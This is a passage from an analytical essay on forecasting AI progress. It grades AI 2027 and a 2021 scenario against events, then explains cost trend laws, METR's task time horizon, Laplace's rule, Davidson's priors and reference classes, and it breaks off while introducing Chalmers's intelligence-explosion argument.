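Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In fact 2027 was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely. A median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as in this invented example:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
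|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 22% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Someone with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 70% chance the event comes later or never.

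When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland also had median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than 2027, at 2028 and 2031 respectively, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By AGI they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So both thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive later than in their scenario.

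Confusing a forecaster's mode with their median can make them seem to have changed their mind more than they did. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Several newspapers compared the old mode of 2027 with newer medians or with results from a new model, which made the delay look longer. The AI Futures Project admits that the authors had not displayed their medians prominently.

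### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the story with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the measures with numbers was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Three of the predictions show how mixed the results were:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
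| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

Their multiplier is 1 if reality keeps pace with the story and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. For a test score, it can be roughly calculated by dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain. The story predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, and it rose 2.5, which gives 0.19. For the valuation, the predicted wait can be divided by the actual wait. The story predicted a $500 billion valuation about two months after publication, and OpenAI took about six months to reach it, which gives 0.33.

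The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category first, such as computing power or revenue, and then combining the categories gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that the equally weighted figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace.

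Suppose, to simplify, that the seven compute predictions all score 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, all score 0.5. The mean of the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the mean of the five categories is only 0.6. Averaging by category gave Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario a lower score, but they reasonably prefer it because they are more sure how much computing power there will be than what a given amount of it will achieve.

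One score also depended on which prediction was used. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their first published curve, which contained an error.

The written predictions did better, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of them to be on pace. But they admit that some, such as the description of companies training models to follow a written list of rules, were already true in April 2025. They also overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals. It is three to nine months in the story, but they put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

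Applying the multiplier to the story's later dates gives a new forecast. The story's jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, those waits become about 32 and 51 months, which moves the jump to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that real progress follows the same path at a steady fraction of the speed. If progress stalls at some stage or takes a different route, the multiplier from 2025 won't show it.

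A score of 65% also doesn't show that the authors were overconfident. Suppose AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the story, 27 months after publication. If it arrived in mid-2028 instead, as Kokotajlo's median implied, it would take 39 months, and events would move at 69% of the story's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 would imply a pace of 36%. On this rough comparison, events in 2025 fit Kokotajlo's median well and moved faster than Lifland's implied.

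The authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. The August list left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so its range isn't directly comparable with the February result. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

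By November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI itself. If that is right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August they had rated AI's contribution to software research as being well behind schedule. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate, so the five-month figure is uncertain too. Still, this measure matters more than most of the others because the second half of the story depends on AI speeding up AI research.

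### An older scenario, from 2021

*AI 2027* can be checked against less than two years of events. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) can be checked against more. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He started with a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge quickly from his account.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander later wrote of the essay that "He got it all right", then added "Okay, not literally all". An independent review, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), is more useful because it assessed each claim separately. Of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024, it rated 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share rated fully right fell with lead time, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

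The reviewer spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. The list also gives equal weight to very different claims. "The hype is building" counts as much as the forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which was far harder to get right. So the total of 19 is less informative than knowing which claims succeeded and which failed.

Nardo (*Forecasting alpha is running out*, 2026) reviewed the essay this December and found that the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then write "notes to self" before answering, and then work as agents. He also expected revenue in 2023 to cover training runs costing more than $100 million, and called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. But he predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet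 split into separately censored territories, including one that Mormons would build for a "Christian Coalition", and neither happened on anything like the scale he described.

Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Its authors agree that this prediction looks wrong.

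The division between technical and political claims has exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw a fight between the United States and China over chips, though he expected export controls in 2024 and they came in 2022. On the technical side, he thought useful agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies would build them.

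Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend a graph of computing power or test scores, but they have no such graph for how voters will respond to AI or whether two governments will negotiate. Kokotajlo says his method was to ask what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities gives little reason to trust the same person's forecasts of abundance, which also depend on deployment and on who receives the gains.

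One success is also a small sample. People still discuss the 2021 essay partly because so much of it came true. A fair test of the method would cover every comparable scenario from that year, including the forgotten ones. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That would be a good comparison, but there are few other scenarios to compare, so being the most accurate doesn't prove much.

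### Fiction that readers can check

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. Collier, who admires Kokotajlo's record, also felt that parts of it read like science fiction. Another critic, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, complains that the thriller plot about an arms race with China overshadows the argument about safety. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. He and his coauthors meant this as an advantage, but a scenario can also make readers believe a forecast more without giving them more evidence for it.

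Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. They have a good case, since a vague essay about rapid progress could not have scored 65%, and they published their misses. Kokotajlo also told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting. He values them because writing out each step can show that a future is more or less plausible than it seemed.

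However, the story can be checked only to a limited extent. Most of its events have no probability attached, so they can't receive a Brier score. The authors also didn't say in advance how far reality could depart from the story before they would call it wrong. They have to judge whether events are "roughly on track" before the multiplier means anything.

It is also easy to give a partly correct story too much credit. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an explosion of AI capabilities by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. OpenAI's revenue then reaches $20 billion. Revenue would probably have grown quickly without any explosion coming, so the likelihood ratio might be only 1.1. Four independent successes of this kind would raise the probability to

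(0.25 × 1.1⁴) / (1 + 0.25 × 1.1⁴) ≈ 0.27

or 27%. A single finding with a ratio of 3, such as solid evidence that AI had doubled the speed of AI research, would raise it from 20% to 43%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a long list of correct predictions about products and revenue can matter less than one result on the disputed step.

The early successes are even weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until the committee votes, so any prediction that comes true before then fits extinction and survival equally well. The endings differ in whether the company slows down and whether its safety work succeeds. Evidence on those points would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on whether developers can control the goals an AI system acquires in training.

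## Projecting from the record: trends and base rates

Kokotajlo's forecasts held up best where he had a trend to extrapolate. Extrapolation has an advantage over writing a story because other people can repeat the calculation and test the method on older data. Where there is no trend to extrapolate, forecasters can still use base rates. Both methods assume that the future will resemble some part of the past, and most disputes are about which part.

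### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers later found steady percentage improvements in many other products, usually at much slower rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore use a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

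*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost after *t* years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. For solar panels *μ* has been about −0.10, so their cost has halved roughly every seven years.

Wright's law, from 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time. If *x* is the total number of units ever made, the cost of the next unit is

*p*(*x*) = *p*(1) × *x*^(−*b*)

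Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). With *b* at 0.32, for instance, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast whenever total production grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, a constant yearly rate of the kind Moore's law predicts. But the laws imply different causes. Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, while under Moore's law the cost falls with time regardless of how many are bought.

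Past data rarely show which of the two laws forecasts better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their forecast errors across many technologies and found that in the vast majority of cases both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. So if both laws predict cheap robots, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either prediction provides alone.

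### Testing trends on past data

The cost of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Over a similar period, the cost of nuclear power in the United States doubled or tripled. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. A skeptic could ask why solar panels shouldn't become expensive again while coal gets cheap. To answer this, Farmer and Lafond tested how often such trends continue.

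One way to project a price is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past prices and continue it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage makes panels expensive this year, the forecast still returns to the old line. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead, using a model called a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

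In this formula, *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change) and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. Each year's cost builds on the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. Forecasts therefore become less accurate the further ahead they reach, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in each record, they pretended not to know what came next, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the later years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

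They also worked out how large the errors should be. If *τ* is the lead time in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

measured against the square of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation. The first *τ* comes from the accumulating shocks. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that compounds every year. Once the lead time is longer than the record, this second term is the larger one. Taking square roots gives the typical error, in multiples of a usual year's fluctuation:

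| Lead time | Drift from 5 yearly changes | From 16 | From 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The actual errors grew with lead time and shrank with longer records, roughly as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the formula matched the data well. At lead times beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to check.

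The central forecast for solar panels, which had 33 yearly changes on record, was a fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. Under the corrected formula, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, which leaves about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same method can compare two technologies. If a rival source cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its price never changed, solar would become cheaper after 11 years under the central forecast. Even after 20 years, though, the chance that solar is cheaper would be only 78%.

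These are some of the best-supported error bars in technology forecasting, but they probably make trends look a little too reliable. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting partway through a record couldn't have known which trends would later fade. They also chose technologies with available data, and products that fail early seldom leave long price records. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972.

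In their data, faster trends are also less steady. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year with fluctuations of a similar size, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year with fluctuations about 40 times as large as milk's. This matters for AI because its best-known trend is faster than any of the 53.

### METR's task time horizon

Because no single price or speed captures what AI can do, METR measures its task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that uses a 50% success rate. At the time, the horizon for leading models was about 50 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

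METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs each. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour task. So this model's horizon is 40 hours at 50% reliability but only 10 hours at 80%.

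People often misread an AI's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on its own. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

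METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures agree with the earlier ones. Growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours is 5.6 doublings, which over the 20 months between the two reports is one doubling every 3.6 months.

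Growth is slower when measured over the longer record. When METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, going from 195.8 days to 196.5 (about six and a half months). Forecasters therefore have to choose between this long record and a shorter one with faster growth. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, but they studied technologies that improved at fairly constant rates.

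### From a working week to a working year

Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about one working year. The number of doublings is

log₂(2,000 / 40) ≈ 5.6

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | July 2028 |
| 4 months | 23 months | October 2028 |
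| 7 months | 40 months | March 2030 |

Even a large error in the starting point may move the forecast date by only a few months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, and counting the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

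The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. One untested source of possible bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. This would make those tasks seem shorter, relative to the easy ones, than they are, and could distort the doubling time.

The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for this forecast. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder. Timing many experts on a task that takes a month is expensive, and METR already uses estimates for some tasks it has not timed reliably.

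### Which curve to extend

All three dates in the table assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so nobody can estimate the ceiling from the data until growth begins to slow. This is a reason not to fit an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

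Small differences in the curve become large at long lead times. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait until 2,000 hours | Wait until 40,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 18 months | 26 months |
| The same | 23 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 29 months | 63 months |

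The first row shows superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 40 months, so the curve must fail before then, or the horizon must stop being a useful measure. *AI 2027*'s timing model used a curve of this type, and some economists fit similar ones to the long-run growth of the world economy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists disagreement about the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from the horizon, since different shapes can lead to vastly different predictions.

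There may be no single natural scale for the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the time horizon's growth in earlier years may have come from passing through this easier range. That can't explain the pace since early 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

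### What drives the trend, and what it measures

A trend continues only if its causes do. AI companies have been spending more on computing power and using more reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A company can raise the share of its computing budget that goes to this training only until it takes up most of the budget. Further growth then has to come from larger budgets or better methods.

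AI could have the opposite effect by speeding up research. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, then the trend has a new cause that was nearly absent from the 2019 to 2024 data, and extending the old trend would underestimate future progress. Which effect will be larger depends on budgets and research, so we can't determine it from the trend alone.

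Forecasters also have to say what a given horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. Like a new hire or a freelancer, a person doing one lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR's reviewers judged work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included some work that depends on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

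Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Recent models have about the same success rate on METR's tasks that last a working week. Performance at OpenAI also varied by task, with agents doing well at checking training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

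Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of data that METR's graph badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He converted models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. These horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

If that ratio is constant, it would only delay the forecasts by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, real work would trail METR's tasks by about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. His evidence covers only a few months and relies on converted scores for the METR side. Employees may also give agents some tasks that can't be done at all,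 which would hold down the success rate however good the agents became. His objection is still serious, because he compares the trend with the kind of work that economic forecasts are about.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use, using less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

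Even for programming, nobody knows which horizon would be enough to replace programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut it to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months, though it rests on an impression rather than a measured trend. By August the team was looking for other methods, partly because they weren't sure any finite horizon would be enough. Their favorite was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work, which is closer to the outcome they want to forecast.

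Predicting abundance or catastrophe requires an even larger inference, because a horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks is not direct evidence about the price of housing or the goals of an AI system.

### Laplace's rule

Some events have never happened, so they have no trend to extend and their observed frequency is zero. Zero is a poor estimate of their probability, because a few failed attempts don't show that something will never happen.

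The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that at first every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *k* years without the event is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of *k* more empty years after *n* have already passed, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance that the event happens at least once in the next *k* years is therefore

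*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so researchers have now spent 70 years without building AGI. For the next ten years, the rule gives

10 / (70 + 10 + 1) ≈ 12%

Counting in months rather than years makes little difference. With 840 months behind us and 120 ahead, the answer is still about 12%.

But in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly anyone should have believed that, however little they knew about computers. The rule also gives the same 12% chance to anything people have tried and failed to do for 70 years, including things that may be impossible.

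### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to fix this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly news of how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what probability that person should have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

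Laplace's rule gave 20%. Davidson replaced it with a family of rules that have four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly used one.
- The start time is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power.

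With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance of success in the next *k* trials after *n* failures works out as

*k* / (*X* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson considered how often researchers succeed with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and how often new technologies transform work and society. From these rates he chose a range for *X* of 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300. By 2021 researchers had failed for 64 years and 16 years remained in the forecast period, so the central estimate was 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%.

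Counting effort instead of years raised the estimate. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly, so the next 16 years would contain an unusually large share of all the attempts ever made.

| Definition of a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

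For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

One could object that progress in research accumulates, so research isn't a series of independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and that it makes little sense to ask whether AGI might have arrived in the first year. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might need, and that the inputs affect the answer far more than the mathematical form does. This is a fair defense of the formula, but it also means that most of the answer depends on the first-trial probability, and Davidson admits that choosing it is highly subjective.

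A more lasting result is that 64 years of failure were weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. If *X* is 300, those failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson found that to get a probability much below 5% by 2036, someone would need to have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point that left out everything known about how AI systems work or how close they are to AGI. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT, and forecasters now have much more evidence to add. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is 12 times as likely to complete week-long software tasks in 2026 if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Odds of 8 to 92 then become about 1 to 1, so the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 8% to about 51%. The 12 is invented, but the example shows that a low base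 rate from 2021 doesn't rule out a high forecast today.

### Which past cases count

Davidson compared AGI with other technologies, but people also compare AI with industrial revolutions and with failed prophecies. Choosing among these comparisons is called the reference class problem. The following rough calculations show how much the forecast depends on the choice.

| Reference class | Past record | Chance in the next ten years |
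|---|---|---|
| Anything tried without success for 70 years | Laplace's rule | 12% |
| Ambitious technologies under development | Davidson's central value, updated to 70 years | 2.6% |
| Transformations of the whole economy | Two (farming and industry) in about 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| The same, counting only from 1700 | One in about 325 years | 3% |
| Prophecies that the world is about to change completely | None fulfilled out of an imagined 100 | 1% |

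Estimates can vary widely even within a single reference class. Changing the starting date for economic transformations multiplies the estimate by 15. The longer period includes more cases, but early farming societies may be a poor guide to a society with universities and research budgets.

The rows also cover slightly different questions. The first two are about whether someone builds AGI, and the next two are about whether the economy is transformed, which could take decades longer. The last is about whether a particular kind of prediction comes true. Some of the disagreement would disappear if people were forecasting the same thing.

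Skeptics often favor the last comparison, because forecasts of AI abundance and AI catastrophe resemble old promises of paradise and warnings of doom. The resemblance is mostly in the conclusions. A preacher who dates the end of the world from scripture has no measurements comparable to METR's, so the preacher's failure is weak evidence about a forecast based on such measurements. But forecasts based on data can also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, even though the forecasters had engineering data. A fairer reference class might be technical forecasts by people who hoped to build the technology.

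The record of extinction prophecies is also flawed because nobody would be left to record one that came true, so survivors will always count zero successes. The failure of these prophecies so far is therefore weaker evidence against them than it looks, though this doesn't make them likely to come true. Prophecies of abundance don't have this problem, because people would be around to record their success.

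People who expect rapid change have their own favorite reference class, the tasks that AI once couldn't do and now can. This class gives a high base rate because it leaves out the tasks that AI still can't do. A fair version would include every task that people expected AI to master by a stated date, such as household chores and driving in all conditions.

### Combining several classes

A forecaster can give several reference classes a weight each and average the results, as Davidson did with his different definitions of a trial. The weights should then change according to how well each class predicted what has happened so far.

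Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to Davidson's rule with *X* at 300. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 70 years without AGI was 1/71, or 1.4%. Under the other rule it was 299/369, or 81%. After 70 years of failure, the weight on Laplace's rule falls from 50% to

0.014 / (0.014 + 0.81) ≈ 1.7%

The combined forecast for the next ten years is then 2.8%, close to the 2.6% from Davidson's rule alone. Here the record is enough to settle most of the disagreement between the rules, because one of them predicted poorly.

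A forecaster can't use the record to choose between classes that all gave the same prediction. The chance of 70 years without AGI was 93% if *X* is 1,000 and 81% if *X* is 300. These values give different chances of AGI in the next ten years, 0.9% and 2.6%, but the failure so far hardly favors either. The weights therefore stay close to the forecaster's initial ones, and Davidson says he set his by intuition.

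Forecasters can limit their freedom by writing down the classes and weights before calculating the result, and by explaining why the cases in each class share the relevant causes with the event being forecast. They can also test a class on older questions, as Farmer and Lafond tested cost trends by forecasting from past years. This works well for the price of solar panels because dozens of technologies have long price records, but there are only two past economic transformations, too few for a useful test.

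Averaging can also hide the main disagreement. Suppose four classes each give a 1% chance and a fifth, based on recent AI progress, gives 60%. With equal weights the average is about 13%, and 12 of those 13 points come from the fifth class. Two forecasters could settle every dispute about the other four and barely change the total. They need to examine whether the fifth class should get a weight of 20%, which depends on whether they expect the causes of recent progress to last.

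## The argument for explosive growth

One reason to expect AI progress to last, or even speed up, is that AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

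Many writers now call this a singularity, a supposed period in which self-reinforcing technological progress becomes extremely fast. Good gave no growth rate in that passage, and most of the later dispute is about growth rates.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

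1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic in the next ten years.

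For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he argues that engineers can usually improve a method such as machine learning after its first success. The third premise repeats Good's step many times, with each machine building a smarter one. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

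If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still smarter than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so an endless series of improvements is not enough to produce an explosion.

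Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many steps as it takes to reach AI++. He also shows that the argument does not depend on a single measure of intelligence. Any ability that helps to produce more of itself would be enough, and programming ability may be one. Other things would then grow explosively only if they increase along with that ability, which Chalmers thinks is more likely for scientific ability than for happiness.

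### Growth that reaches infinity

If a quantity *x* grows in proportion to itself, then

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*

and growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If it grows in proportion to a higher power of itself,

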